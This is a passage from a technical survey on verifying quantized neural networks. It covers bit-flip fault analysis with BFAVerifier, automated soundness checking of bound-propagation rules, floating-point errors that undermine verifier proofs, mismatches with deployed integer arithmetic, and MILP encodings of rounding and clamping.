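SymPoly, the abstract domain in BFAVerifier, keeps DeepPoly's two linear forms and two numbers per node and adds rules for an uncertain parameter. It represents the parameter by an interval from w_l to w_u that contains all its possible values. This already loses some precision, because the interval can also include values the parameter cannot take. For example, a single bit flip cannot turn 5 into 2, 3 or 6, but the interval from 1 to 7 includes all three.

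**Weights on hidden neurons.** Take a neuron h = ReLU(a) with lower form L, upper form U, and numbers lo and hi. A ReLU output is never negative, so

w_l · h ≤ w · h ≤ w_u · h

Both outer expressions have known coefficients. Replacing h by the appropriate form then gives a rule for each possible sign of the interval.

| Interval of w | Lower form of w · h | Upper form of w · h | Lower number | Upper number |
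|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_l ≥ 0 | w_l · L | w_u · U | w_l · lo | w_u · hi |
| w_u ≤ 0 | w_l · U | w_u · L | w_l · hi | w_u · lo |
| w_l < 0 < w_u | w_l · U | w_u · U | w_l · hi | w_u · hi |

The inequality above proves the forms sound in all three cases. It also shows why SymPoly bounds the weight and the ReLU together. Suppose that a ranges from −1 to 3, the lower form of h is a, and w ranges from 1 to 2. At a = −1, the lower form alone would permit h = −1, so multiplying the relaxed neuron by the weight would give a lower bound of −2. SymPoly's lower form is 1 · a, which gives −1.

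**Weights on network inputs.** An input x can be negative, so the rule depends on its range from x_l to x_u.

- If x_l ≥ 0, the lower form of w · x is w_l · x and the upper form is w_u · x.
- If x_u ≤ 0, the two forms swap.
- If x_l < 0 < x_u, the upper line joins (x_l, w_l · x_l) to (x_u, w_u · x_u), and the lower line joins (x_l, w_u · x_l) to (x_u, w_l · x_u).

For x from −1 to 2 and w from 1 to 3, the upper line bounding wx is (7x + 4)/3 and the lower line is (5x − 4)/3. Implementers should use the formulas in the paper's main text, because the appendix swaps the slopes of these two lines.

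**Biases.** An uncertain bias multiplies nothing. The lower form of the pre-activation uses the smallest possible bias and the upper form uses the largest.

SymPoly adds a node t = w · h on the affected connection. The next neuron's sum then contains t with coefficient 1 in place of the uncertain product, and its other terms stay the same. All coefficients are now known, so back-substitution can replace t by its linear bounds, as it does for any other variable.

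The rules extend to other activation functions. A sigmoid is always positive, so the same inequality applies, but tanh can be negative and needs more cases. A rounded and clamped neuron is never negative, so the rule for hidden neurons is also sound for fully quantized networks, although Zhang and colleagues don't apply it to them.

### One corrupted weight in the running example

In the running example, the first hidden neuron multiplies x₁ by the stored weight 5. We calculated the bounds below by combining SymPoly's rule for uncertain weights, the rounding rule Zhang and colleagues introduced for QEBVerif, and whole-number tightening.

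If the sign bit stays intact, one flip turns 5 into 1, 4 or 7, so w ranges from 1 to 7. The input x₁ is never negative, and therefore

(x₁ − x₂)/16 ≤ a₁ ≤ (7x₁ − x₂)/16

Rounding lowers the lower form of r₁ by 0.5 and raises the upper form by 0.5. The lower form then has a minimum of −0.6875 at (6, 9), and the upper form has a maximum of 5.5625 at (12, 3). Since r₁ is an integer, it lies between 0 and 5. The neuron is always active and stays below the limit of 15, so h₁ = r₁.

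The second hidden neuron doesn't use the corrupted weight and keeps its upper form, (r₂ + 2)/3. The output is y = 0.25h₁ + 0.75h₂, which gives

y ≤ 0.25 · ((7x₁ − x₂)/16 + 0.5) + 0.25 · ((−3x₁ + 3x₂)/16 + 2.5)

y ≤ (2x₁ + x₂)/32 + 0.75

At x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 9, the upper bound is 1.781, compared with 1.406 for the intact network. Substituting the lower forms gives −0.172 as the lower bound. Stopping the substitution at the hidden neurons and using their stored numbers improves the lower bound to 0.

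A flipped sign bit turns the weight into −3. The pre-activation is then at most −21/16, so h₁ is always 0 and the output depends only on h₂.

| Stored weight | Exact output range | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (intact) | 0.25 to 1.0 | 0.25 to 1.406 |
| 1, 4 or 7 | 0 to 1.25 | 0 to 1.781 |
| −3 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.766 |

The intact network never outputs more than 1.0, but when the weight is corrupted to 7, it outputs 1.25 at (12, 3). The bounds prove that no single bit flip in this weight can push the output above 1.8. They can't prove the tighter limit of 1.5, although it also holds.

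Treating the weight as an interval loses no precision in this example. Separate runs for 1, 4 and 7 would give the same overall bounds, because the run for 7 gives the upper bound of 1.781 and the run for 1 gives the lower bound of 0.

The rule for hidden neurons applies, for example, to the output weight of h₂, which is stored as 3 and becomes 1, 2, 7 or −5 after one bit flip. For the interval from 1 to 7, the upper form of w · h₂ is 7(r₂ + 2)/3, which gives an upper bound of 2.240 on the output. The exact maximum is 2.0, twice that of the intact network. For −5, the lower form is −5(r₂ + 2)/3, which gives a lower bound of −1.073. The exact minimum is −1.0.

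### One run per interval instead of one per corruption

BFAVerifier checks every parameter in turn.

1. It computes two intervals that together contain all possible corrupted values, one without negative numbers and one without positive numbers.
2. It runs SymPoly once for each interval.
3. If a run doesn't prove the property, BFAVerifier halves the interval and tries each part again, if necessary down to single values.
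4. It adds every parameter that it still can't prove safe to a list for the exact stage.

Splitting at zero avoids the mixed-sign case, whose bounds are the loosest. An easy parameter needs only two runs, however many corrupted values it has, while the naive approach requires a DeepPoly run for each value.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 28 MNIST classifiers with three or five hidden layers of 10 to 1,024 neurons and with 4-bit or 8-bit parameters. For each network they used 20 images and three radii, where radius 0 means the image itself. All of the resulting input regions were robust before any parameter was corrupted. They sampled 100 weights and up to 100 biases per layer. The table gives the share of sampled parameters that both approaches proved safe.

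| Radius | 4 bits, 1 flip | 4 bits, up to 4 flips | 8 bits, 1 flip | 8 bits, up to 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.55% | 98.07% | 99.03% | 98.41% |
| 2 | 97.98% | 97.42% | 98.41% | 97.66% |
| 4 | 95.94% | 95.06% | 96.19% | 95.11% |

The percentage of parameters that only the naive method proved safe was zero to two decimal places. BFAVerifier was faster, taking 14 GPU hours for the 4-bit networks, compared with about 73 for the naive method, and 15 for the 8-bit networks, compared with 488. Halving the intervals took less than an hour of BFAVerifier's time at each precision, and without it up to 0.59% of the parameters would have remained unproved.

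BFAVerifier proved up to 0.11% of the parameters safe where the naive method failed, even though a wider interval includes more networks. The interval also changes the ranges of later neurons, and the analysis may then choose different lines for them, which are occasionally better. Similarly, in the running example, a single interval from −3 to 7 for the corrupted weight gives an upper bound of 1.764 on the output, slightly below the 1.781 for the interval from 1 to 7.

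### From safe parameters to safe networks

A network tolerates any single corrupted parameter only if all of its parameters are safe, so a high percentage of safe parameters can be misleading. The smallest classifier has 8,280 parameters. If 99.7% of them are safe, about 25 remain, and corrupting one of these may break the property.

BFAVerifier passes the remaining parameters to a mixed-integer solver, which uses their actual corrupted values instead of intervals. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination on all parameters of the smaller classifiers with a limit of one hour per task, and it settled all 2,160 tasks. The paper gives details for 8-bit parameters, radius 0 and one flipped bit, with 20 images per network.

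| Hidden layers × neurons | Proved by bounds | Proved by solver | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The bounds left 73 of these 120 tasks open. The property was false in 69 of them, so imprecision was responsible for only four. Computing the bounds took between 30 seconds and 6 minutes on average, and the solver took less than a second. The exact problem is small because few parameters remain and the input region is a single image.

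The ACAS Xu networks were far more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions, because DeepPoly could prove few properties of the original ones even without corruption. They chose 55 combinations of network and property that DeepPoly could prove for the intact 8-bit networks, and tested each with up to one, two and four bits flipped in a single parameter. Of these 165 tasks, the bounds proved 11 and the solver proved 3. The solver ran out of time on 18 and found counterexamples for the other 133, so corrupting one parameter was enough to violate the property in at least four fifths of the tasks.

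Larger input regions make the bounds less conclusive. The next table adds up the results for two larger MNIST classifiers, one with three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one with five. Each row covers 240 tasks across both precisions and all three limits on flipped bits.

| Radius | Proved by bounds | Proved by solver | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 239 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
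| 2 | 228 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 125 | 16 | 11 | 88 |

At radius 4, the bounds prove the property for about half of the tasks, and the solver runs out of time on most of the rest. Computing the bounds alone takes about 12 minutes per task at radius 0 and 34 minutes at the larger radii. Extending the solver's time limit to four hours settled some of the unresolved tasks, mostly by proving the property. The paper's summary table lists all 360 tasks for the smaller of these two networks as solved, but its columns show 34 timeouts and add up to 326 solved tasks.

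Even without a complete proof, the list of unproved parameters is useful because protecting only those parameters rules out every harmful corruption that the analysis considers. The unproved parameters were concentrated in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks and were mostly in the middle layers of the small MNIST networks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and networks with fewer bits tend to be more robust to bit flips, but the evidence is mixed on both points. The solver found counterexamples for the 5 × 50 network on all 20 images but none for the smaller 5 × 30 network. In the two larger classifiers, it found 7 counterexamples at 4 bits and 13 at 8 bits, which supports the claim about precision. But the share of sampled parameters proved safe was slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4 in every setting.

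### What limits the method

Allowing two corrupted parameters instead of one would require checking every pair, and the classifier with 109,700 parameters has about 6 billion pairs. SymPoly's rules can handle several uncertain parameters at once, but Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group the pairs so that a few runs cover many of them.

A convolutional layer reuses each stored weight at many positions, so one corrupted weight affects many products. SymPoly has to relax each of these products, which may loosen the bounds considerably.

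The largest classifier tested has 5,120 hidden neurons and about 6 million parameters, but the researchers report results only for a sample of the parameters in networks of that size. The largest networks for which they report complete checks have 500 hidden neurons.

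## Whether the computed bounds are sound

A bound is useful only if no input in the region can break it. For a quantized network, that depends on three claims:

- In exact arithmetic, every abstract transformer encloses the operation it represents.
- The program never prints a tighter bound than those rules allow.
- The network in the analysis adds, rounds and clamps exactly as the deployed one does.

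The soundness proofs by Zhang and colleagues and by Debbas and colleagues cover only the rules for computing bounds. A programming error or a different rounding mode on the target chip can still make a bound false, so the implementation and the chip's rounding need to be checked separately.

### Checking the rules with a solver

An analysis applies one rule at a time, so it is enough to prove each rule separately. For bounds of the DeepPoly kind, take a neuron n = f(p) and let lo′, hi′, L′ and U′ be the numbers and forms that the rule returns. The general soundness condition, that a transformer loses no possible result, then becomes

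p lies within its bounds and n = f(p) ⟹ lo′ ≤ n ≤ hi′ and L′ ≤ n ≤ U′

An automatic solver such as Z3 can check this by searching for a counterexample. To test the chord used as the lower line for the upper limit C, it looks for numbers that satisfy

l < C < u, l ≤ p ≤ u, min(p, C) < l + (C − l)(p − l)/(u − l)

No such numbers exist, so the chord is valid for every range and every limit.

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language in which an analysis takes tens of lines, instead of the thousands in existing libraries, and can be checked for soundness automatically. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) gave the language a formal semantics and presented a stronger checker, ProveSound.

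1. It creates one symbolic neuron for the output of an operation and one for each input, with unknown values and unknown bounds. It assumes that these bounds are valid.
2. If the rule replaces the variables inside a linear form, ProveSound writes that form out with unknown coefficients and further symbolic neurons.
3. It runs the rule on these symbols to obtain the new bounds.
4. It asks Z3 whether the assumptions imply that the new bounds are valid.

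The symbolic neurons stand for any part of any network to which the rule could apply, so one successful query covers networks with any number of layers. However, the user sets a limit on the number of neurons per layer.

Back-substitution repeats an unknown number of times, so whoever writes the analysis must supply a condition that should hold throughout, for example that the current expression is never below the neuron's value. ProveSound checks this condition and then uses it to prove the final bound. This is the induction from the DeepPoly proof, in a form that a machine can check. If the condition is too weak, ProveSound can fail to prove a sound rule.

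Singh and colleagues proved the rules of six existing analyses or families of analyses, including intervals, DeepPoly and DeepZ. The table gives the solver's time in seconds for some of the operations. The limit for weighted sums was 2,048 neurons per layer.

| Operation | Intervals | DeepPoly | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of two neurons | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| ReLU6 (clamp to 0 and 6) | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
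| HardTanh (clamp to −1 and 1) | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Weighted sum | 541 | 890 | 855 |

They also proved a version of the ReLU rule in which the slope of the lower line is a variable between 0 and 1, so the proof covers every slope that a search like α-CROWN's could choose.

The unsound rules that ProveSound refuted were correct analyses into which Singh and colleagues had inserted random errors. ProveSound detected most errors in single-neuron operations within a second, but the slowest case, a pooling operation, took 30 minutes. These results show that ProveSound can find mistakes, but not how often published rules contain them.

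At least one published rule does: the misprinted lower bound in QEBVerif's activation rules. Write v for the original pre-activation, v_l for its minimum, q for the quantized one and d_l for the lower bound on q − v. A solver would look for values with

v ≥ v_l ≥ 0, q − v ≥ d_l, max(q, 0) − v < max(−v_l, d_l)

The earlier counterexample is a solution, so this check would have caught the misprint. No solution exists when v_l is replaced with the maximum of v.

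### Rounding is still a gap

ProveSound's evaluation covers clamping because it includes ReLU6, which is the clamp with C = 6. However, none of the evaluated operations rounds, so the evaluation does not cover a complete quantized neuron.

The rule that adds and subtracts half a unit would be easy to include because it follows directly from the fact that the rounded value r differs from the pre-activation a by at most ½. Whole-number tightening and the joint rule for zonotopes are harder because they rely on r being an integer, and ProveSound's queries involve only real numbers. For a fixed C, one could split the staircase into its C + 1 steps and check each with a separate query, which means 16 steps for a 4-bit neuron and 256 for an 8-bit one.

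### From rules to code

Proving a specification sound doesn't guarantee that a separately written library is sound. Programmers often change an analysis to save time, and the original proof may not cover the change. Singh and colleagues give two examples based on DeepPoly, one that stops back-substitution after two layers and one that reuses linear forms computed for earlier layers. ProveSound proved both variants sound.

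A programmer can introduce errors when translating a correct rule from single neurons to whole layers. If column j of a weight matrix holds the weights on neuron j of the previous layer, replacing that layer's neurons by their linear bounds means multiplying each column by the slope for its neuron. Code that instead multiplies the rows returns different bounds without raising an error. Singh and colleagues point out that NumPy and PyTorch align the slopes with the matrix by a default rule, which can silently give the wrong result. Their compiler, Neuton, derives the alignment from the specification, and they prove that the generated code preserves the specification's meaning.

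This removes one source of error. But ProveSound's proofs assume exact real arithmetic, while the compiled program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result.

### How rounding in the verifier falsifies a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit these errors. Their main target was MIPVerify, a verifier for real-valued networks that is complete in theory and uses the Gurobi solver. For each image, they proceeded in three steps.

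1. They reduced the brightness until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust. Reducing it by less than a further 10^−7 of the original brightness would have changed the answer.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted image on which the correct class had almost the smallest possible lead.
3. They changed small patches of that image at random, by at most 2 · 10^−7 per pixel at a time, until the network's prediction changed.

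They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five implementations of the same convolution, making 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the other implementations, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The looser bounds of CROWN, a linear-bound method similar to DeepPoly, gave some protection because they left a margin much larger than the numerical error. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. This margin is not guaranteed, however. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron stays exactly at its activation threshold and the competing score is only 10^−7. CROWN certified this network as robust, but they found counterexamples for all five implementations.

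In these attacks, both the verifier and the network used floating-point arithmetic. A quantized network that runs on integers has no numerical error, so the only such error is the verifier's.

### Where the error enters in the running example

The weights, inputs and half units of the running example are all binary fractions (integers divided by a power of two). Floating-point numbers represent them exactly if they need few enough digits. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold every integer up to 2^24, which is enough for the sum of 514 products of 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. Integer interval analysis can use integer sums and bit shifts instead of floating-point arithmetic.

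The slopes of relaxations are different because computing them requires a division. The upper line for the second hidden neuron is

h₂ ≤ (17/52)(r₂ + 2.1875)

The slope 17/52 has no exact binary representation because 52 = 4 · 13. The nearest 32-bit number is about 4.6 · 10^−9 too small. The stored line is therefore 2^−26 (about 1.5 · 10^−8) below the ReLU at the upper end of the range, r₂ = 1.0625, so it is not an upper bound there. The error is harmless here because r₂ is an integer and never equals 1.0625.

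Whole-number tightening removes this accidental protection. The line becomes (r₂ + 2)/3, which passes exactly through the point r₂ = 1, h₂ = 1 produced by the input (6, 9). The nearest 32-bit floating-point number to 1/3 is slightly too large, so the stored line is still valid, but the nearest 64-bit number is slightly too small, so the line excludes the network's actual value by 2^−54. Higher precision can therefore make a bound unsound even though it reduces the rounding error.

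Storing the result adds another error. The exact upper bound on the output, before tightening, is 2401/1664, or about 1.443, and the nearest 32-bit number is 9 · 10^−9 below it.

Errors this small rarely change a conclusion about the quantized output. In the example, all outputs are multiples of 0.25, so a proof that the output never exceeds 1.0 could be wrong only if some output reached 1.25. That would take a numerical error of at least 0.25. Jia and Rinard suggest using the same principle to make inference exact. If every correct result is a multiple of some step size and the numerical error is less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the correct result.

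Rounding inside the analysis can turn a small error into an error of a full unit, both in interval analysis and when tightening bounds to whole numbers. A bound on quantization error is not protected from small errors at the output either, because the original network's outputs are not multiples of a fixed step.

### Three remedies

Outward rounding rounds every operation up when the program computes an upper bound and down when it computes a lower bound, so rounding errors can only loosen the bounds. This is enough for numerical bounds, but the safe direction for rounding a slope depends on the sign of the variable it multiplies. In an upper bound, for example, the slope in (17/52)r₂ must be rounded up for r₂ = 1 and down for r₂ = −2. The program can store an interval that contains the exact slope and choose the safe endpoint when it substitutes a value for r₂. Jia and Rinard note that DeepPoly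 and DeepZ already keep upper and lower rounding bounds, but that most such methods ignored floating-point error at the time.

Exact rational arithmetic avoids the problem by storing 17/52 as a pair of integers. But the fractions grow, because each unstable neuron can introduce new factors into the denominators. Jia and Rinard doubt that exact solvers would be fast enough for complete verifiers of real-valued networks. They add that the results would apply only to an exact implementation of the network, which they had not found in any deep-learning library. Integer inference implements a quantized network exactly, so exact arithmetic is more useful here than in their setting.

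An analysis can also use a slope that can be stored exactly. The steeper line (21/64)(r₂ + 2.1875) also lies above the ReLU over the whole range, and its coefficients are binary fractions. It raises the upper bound on the output from 1.443 to 1.445, and 32-bit arithmetic computes the new bound without error. In deep networks, the products of such slopes eventually need too many digits to store exactly, so outward rounding is still necessary as a fallback.

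Zhang and colleagues report that QEBVerif uses 32-bit floating-point numbers throughout. The half unit in its rules covers only the rounding of the network's neurons, so it doesn't account for rounding errors in the tool's own arithmetic. Neither the algorithms nor the description of the implementation mentions outward rounding. The soundness theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the bounds that the tool prints, and a strict guarantee would require inspecting the code or recomputing the bounds in exact arithmetic. The tool's exact stage relies on Gurobi, as MIPVerify does, so the claim that it is complete also assumes that the solver makes no numerical errors.

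### When the deployed arithmetic is different

QEBVerif's model adds all the products exactly and rounds once per neuron. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* instead defines a quantized network with a rounding mode and an overflow mode, which the network applies after every addition and multiplication. Two networks with the same stored weights can therefore compute different functions.

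The next table shows four ways a chip or runtime could differ from the model in the running example. The slack is the range of possible values of r − a, the rounded result minus the exact pre-activation.

| Deployed arithmetic | Slack needed | Input | Modelled output | Deployed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds down | −1 to 0 | (10, 3) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Rounds twice, after shifts of 3 bits and 1 bit | −¾ to ¾ | (9, 6) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
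| Rounds each of n products before adding | −n/2 to n/2 | (6, 8) | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Adds in 6 bits and wraps around | no small slack suffices | (12, 3) | 1.0 | 0 |

Dropping the fractional bits with a shift rounds down. At (10, 3), the first pre-activation is 47/16, or 2.9375, and becomes 2 instead of 3. The rule for rounding to the nearest integer gives a lower bound of 0.609 on the output at this input, but the deployed network returns 0.5, so the bound is unsound. In a hidden layer, rounding towards zero has the same effect as rounding down, because ReLU turns negative results into 0. In a layer without ReLU, negative values rounded towards zero would need slack from 0 to 1 instead.

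Some integer runtimes rescale in two stages and round after each, which can give a different result from rounding once. At (9, 6), the weighted sum is 39. Dividing by 8 gives 4.875, which rounds to 5, and halving that gives 2.5, which rounds up to 3. A single division by 16 gives 2.4375, which rounds to 2.

Rounding each product makes the slack grow with the number of inputs. A neuron with 100 inputs needs 50 units of slack on each side instead of half a unit, which would make most bounds useless. The table assumes that ties round to the nearest even integer. At (6, 8), the deployed network outputs 1.25, which is higher than any output of the modelled network and higher than the linear upper bound at that input, 1.22.

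A signed 6-bit accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, can store −32 to 31. At (12, 3), the first weighted sum is 57, which overflows and wraps around to −7, so the neuron outputs 0. No linear bound can stay close to a function with such a jump, so the practical solution is to prove that overflow cannot happen. The analysis adds up the largest possible absolute values of the products and the bias, and compares the total with the accumulator's limit. With 8-bit weights and inputs and no bias, a signed 32-bit accumulator can add at least 65,793 products without overflow, whereas a 16-bit one is only guaranteed to hold one.

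If an accumulator saturates, meaning that it stays at its limit instead of wrapping around, the result can depend on the order of additions. With a range of −128 to 127, adding 100 and 100 and then subtracting 100 gives 27, but subtracting 100 before the second addition gives 100. Integer sums that don't saturate are the same in any order, but floating-point sums can differ. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which in double precision with rounding down is 0 from left to right but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

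### Scale factors and zero points

The running example uses powers of two as scale factors, but PyTorch's scheme allows any positive scale. If the inputs, weights and outputs of a layer have scales s_x, s_w and s_y, the layer must multiply its integer sum by

m = s_x · s_w / s_y

Integer-only runtimes approximate m by M/2^k, where M is an integer, so that a multiplication and a shift replace the division. If m = 1/3 and k = 8, then M = 85. A sum of 3,000 should become 1,000, but the runtime computes 996.09 and rounds it to 996. Real runtimes use far more bits for M, so the difference is tiny, but it can still move a value across a rounding threshold. The simplest sound rule is to use M/2^k instead of m in the linear forms. This adds no slack, and the coefficient is again a binary fraction.

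Zero points don't need slack either. If the weight w has zero point z_w and the input x has zero point z_x, their product becomes

(w − z_w)(x − z_x) = (w − z_w)x − (w − z_w)z_x

The weight and both zero points are constants, so the expression is still linear in x. The output's zero point only moves the lower kink of ReLU. Rules that require non-negative neurons, such as BFAVerifier's rule for corrupted weights, must use the neuron's value minus its zero point.

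A tester can check much of the model exhaustively. Once a neuron has its weighted sum, the remaining steps (rescaling, rounding and clamping) depend only on that integer, so the tester can run the deployed code for these steps on every possible sum and compare the results with the model. A 16-bit sum has 65,536 possible values and a 32-bit sum has about 4.3 billion, which is still feasible. If all the results agree and the sum cannot overflow, the layer's arithmetic matches the model on every input. The comparison would not detect code that reads the wrong weight or pixel, so the tester should also compare complete layers on sample inputs.

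### Tests that can expose an unsound bound

On a tiny network, a tester can run every input in the region and check that each output lies within the computed bounds. Any violation proves that the bounds are unsound. If there is none, the bounds are correct for that network and region, but the program may still contain errors.

An exhaustive test can miss a mistake when the bounds are loose. In the running example, the tightened rules give an upper bound of 1.406, while the largest output is 1.0, so a faulty program that printed an upper bound of 1.1 would pass the test on all 49 inputs. The test also misses a wrong rounding rule. A network that rounds down has outputs between 0.25 and 0.75, which lie within the linear bounds for rounding to nearest, 0.203 and 1.443. Testing each input as its own region reveals this mistake, because the output at (10, 3) is 0.5, below the lower bound of 0.609.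 Tests should therefore include very small regions and compare every hidden neuron's value with its bounds, not only the final output.

Tests also miss errors in rules they never apply. No neuron in the example comes near the limit of 15, so an error in the upper-limit rule would not affect the result. The example doesn't trigger the misprinted QEBVerif rule either. Tiny random networks with two or three bits reach more of these cases because their neurons often hit the limits. One can measure how good a set of tests is by planting errors, as Singh and colleagues did for ProveSound, and counting how many the tests detect.

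For a large network, a tester can only sample the inputs, and random samples tend to miss those that would expose an unsound bound. The second hidden neuron of the running example is active at only one of the 49 inputs, and ten random draws have an 81% chance of missing it. With hundreds of pixels, the chance of hitting an extreme input is far smaller. Searches like Jia and Rinard's are more effective because they start where the verified property barely holds and even a small error can produce a counterexample.

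## From bounds to a verdict

Sound bounds can prove a property, but refuting one usually takes an actual input that violates it. If a verifier can do neither, it returns "unknown", and a slower method has to settle the question.

### Comparing two scores

If a property limits a single output, the verifier compares the output's bound with the limit. To verify a classifier's robustness, it compares the correct class's score with every other score, which takes nine comparisons for ten classes.

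Subtracting the intervals of two scores is sound but often far too loose. To illustrate this, we add a second output to the running example:

- s₁ = (h₁ + 3h₂)/4, the existing output
- s₂ = (3h₁ + 3h₂)/4

Suppose the verifier has to prove that the second class always wins. Integer intervals place s₁ between 0.25 and 1.75 and s₂ between 0.75 and 3.75, so s₂ − s₁ is at least −1. Linear bounds on each score raise this lower bound only to −0.834. Even the exact range of each score would not prove the claim, because s₂ can be as low as 0.75 and s₁ as high as 1.0, though not at the same input.

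As in DeepPoly, a better test treats the difference as one more output and collects terms first:

s₂ − s₁ = (3h₁ + 3h₂ − h₁ − 3h₂)/4 = 0.5h₁

The second neuron cancels. Replacing h₁ by its lower form, a₁ − 0.5, gives

s₂ − s₁ ≥ 0.156x₁ − 0.031x₂ − 0.25

The minimum is 0.406, at (6, 9). Because it is positive, the network assigns all 49 inputs to the second class. Interval analysis can use the same method for the last hidden layer, where it gives the exact minimum of 0.5. Back-substitution can also cancel terms from earlier layers.

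The scores in a quantized network are multiples of a fixed step, so two classes can easily tie. If the lower bound on the difference between their scores is 0, the prediction may depend on how the software breaks ties, so the verifier should either require a positive bound or model the tie-breaking rule.

### Proved, unknown and refuted

Three properties of the original single-output example illustrate the possible outcomes. Its exact output range is 0.25 to 1.0.

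| Property | True? | Intervals (upper bound 1.75) | Linear bounds (upper bound 1.443) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output below 1.5 | Yes | Unknown | Proved |
| Output below 1.2 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Output below 0.9 | No | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the refinements in earlier sections proves the second property in a single pass. Whole-number tightening lowers the upper bound to 1.406, and the joint zonotope rule lowers it to 1.308. Because outputs are multiples of 0.25, either bound can be rounded down to 1.25, which is still too high.

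The third property is false, but an upper bound above 0.9 doesn't prove this. Bounds alone could refute the property only if the lower bound were at least 0.9, in which case every input would violate it. Otherwise the verifier needs a counterexample. The corner where the linear upper bound is highest, (12, 9), is a natural candidate, but the network outputs only 0.75 there.

EQV searches for counterexamples by following the gradient and, like the training method of Lechner and colleagues, treats the derivative of rounding as 1. To do this, Huang and colleagues make a copy of the network and replace round(x) by

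round(x) + x − x′

where x′ has the same value as x but counts as a constant when the software computes derivatives. The expression therefore has the value of round(x) and the derivative of x. Simply deleting the rounding would pass slightly wrong values to later layers, and the error in the gradient would accumulate.

At the centre of the running example, (9, 6), the second neuron is inactive and this gradient is (5/64, −1/64), so x₁ should increase and x₂ should decrease. Moving as far as the region allows leads to (12, 3), where the output is 1.0, which refutes the property in one step. A search that finds nothing leaves the question open, because it could have missed a counterexample.

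### Splitting the input region

If the verdict is "unknown", a verifier can split the region and prove the property for each part, as Lechner and colleagues do with intervals. The parts have narrower ranges, so fewer neurons are unstable and the bounds are tighter.

The next table shows this applied to "output below 1.2". Each split halves the widest side of the unproved part. The second bound is the better of the tightened linear bound and the interval bound.

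| Splits | Part still unproved | Interval bound | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ from 6 to 12, x₂ from 3 to 9 | 1.75 | 1.406 |
| 1 | x₁ from 6 to 9, x₂ from 3 to 9 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | x₁ from 6 to 9, x₂ from 7 to 9 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | x₁ from 6 to 7, x₂ from 7 to 9 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | x₁ from 6 to 7, x₂ = 9 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Linear bounds help after the first split, but both methods need five splits because of the input (6, 9). The linear form adds half a unit to both neurons there, which gives 1.25 instead of the true 1.0. Only exact rounding at the isolated point removes this excess.

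Splitting works well with two inputs but scales badly as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels would create 2^784 parts. A verifier can split selectively, but Lechner and colleagues found that splitting settled few additional images. QEBVerif and EQV instead pass unresolved questions to an exact solver.

### Rounding and clamping as integer constraints

An exact method uses a solver to search the region for an input that violates the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. This search can be written as an integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities whose variables must be integers. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also allows real-valued variables.

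The second hidden neuron of the running example illustrates the encoding. Its weighted sum is s = 3x₂ − 3x₁, and its pre-activation is a₂ = s/16.

1. **Inputs.** The variables x₁ and x₂ are integers with 6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 12 and 3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 9.
2. **Rounding.** An integer variable r₂ must satisfy r₂ − a₂ ≤ ½ and a₂ − r₂ ≤ ½ − ε. The small constant ε makes ties round up. Since a₂ is a multiple of 1/16, ε = 1/16 is exact, and multiplying by 16 gives 16r₂ − 8 ≤ s ≤ 16r₂ + 7.
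3. **Lower limit.** A variable p₂ represents max(r₂, 0). It uses a Boolean variable b and a large constant M in four constraints: p₂ ≥ 0, p₂ ≥ r₂, p₂ ≤ r₂ + M(1 − b) and p₂ ≤ Mb. If b = 1, they force p₂ = r₂. If b = 0, they force p₂ = 0.
4. **Upper limit.** A second Boolean variable encodes h₂ = min(p₂, 15) in the same way.
5. **Property.** To test "output below 1.2", the program requires the opposite, (h₁ + 3h₂)/4 ≥ 1.2.

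At (6, 9), for instance, s is 9 and only r₂ = 1 satisfies the rounding constraints. Apart from ε, these are the inequalities that the linear rule for rounding uses, but here they are exact because r₂ must be an integer. Huang and colleagues use this encoding for PyTorch networks, with two Boolean variables per maximum instead of one and with ε chosen to suit the scale factors.

Networks that round down need different constants. In 2022, Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the constraints

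a − δ ≤ r ≤ a

leave exactly one integer r after a shift by F bits, provided that δ is at least 1 − 2^(−F) and less than 1. For example, shifting 55 by two bits gives 13.75, and δ = 0.75 leaves only r = 13. With δ = 0.5, no integer would lie between 13.25 and 13.75. The program would then have no solution, and a verifier would mistake this for a proof that no counterexample exists. For numbers of B bits, Mistry and colleagues recommend δ = 1 − 2^(−2B) throughout the network.

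### How bounds shrink the problem

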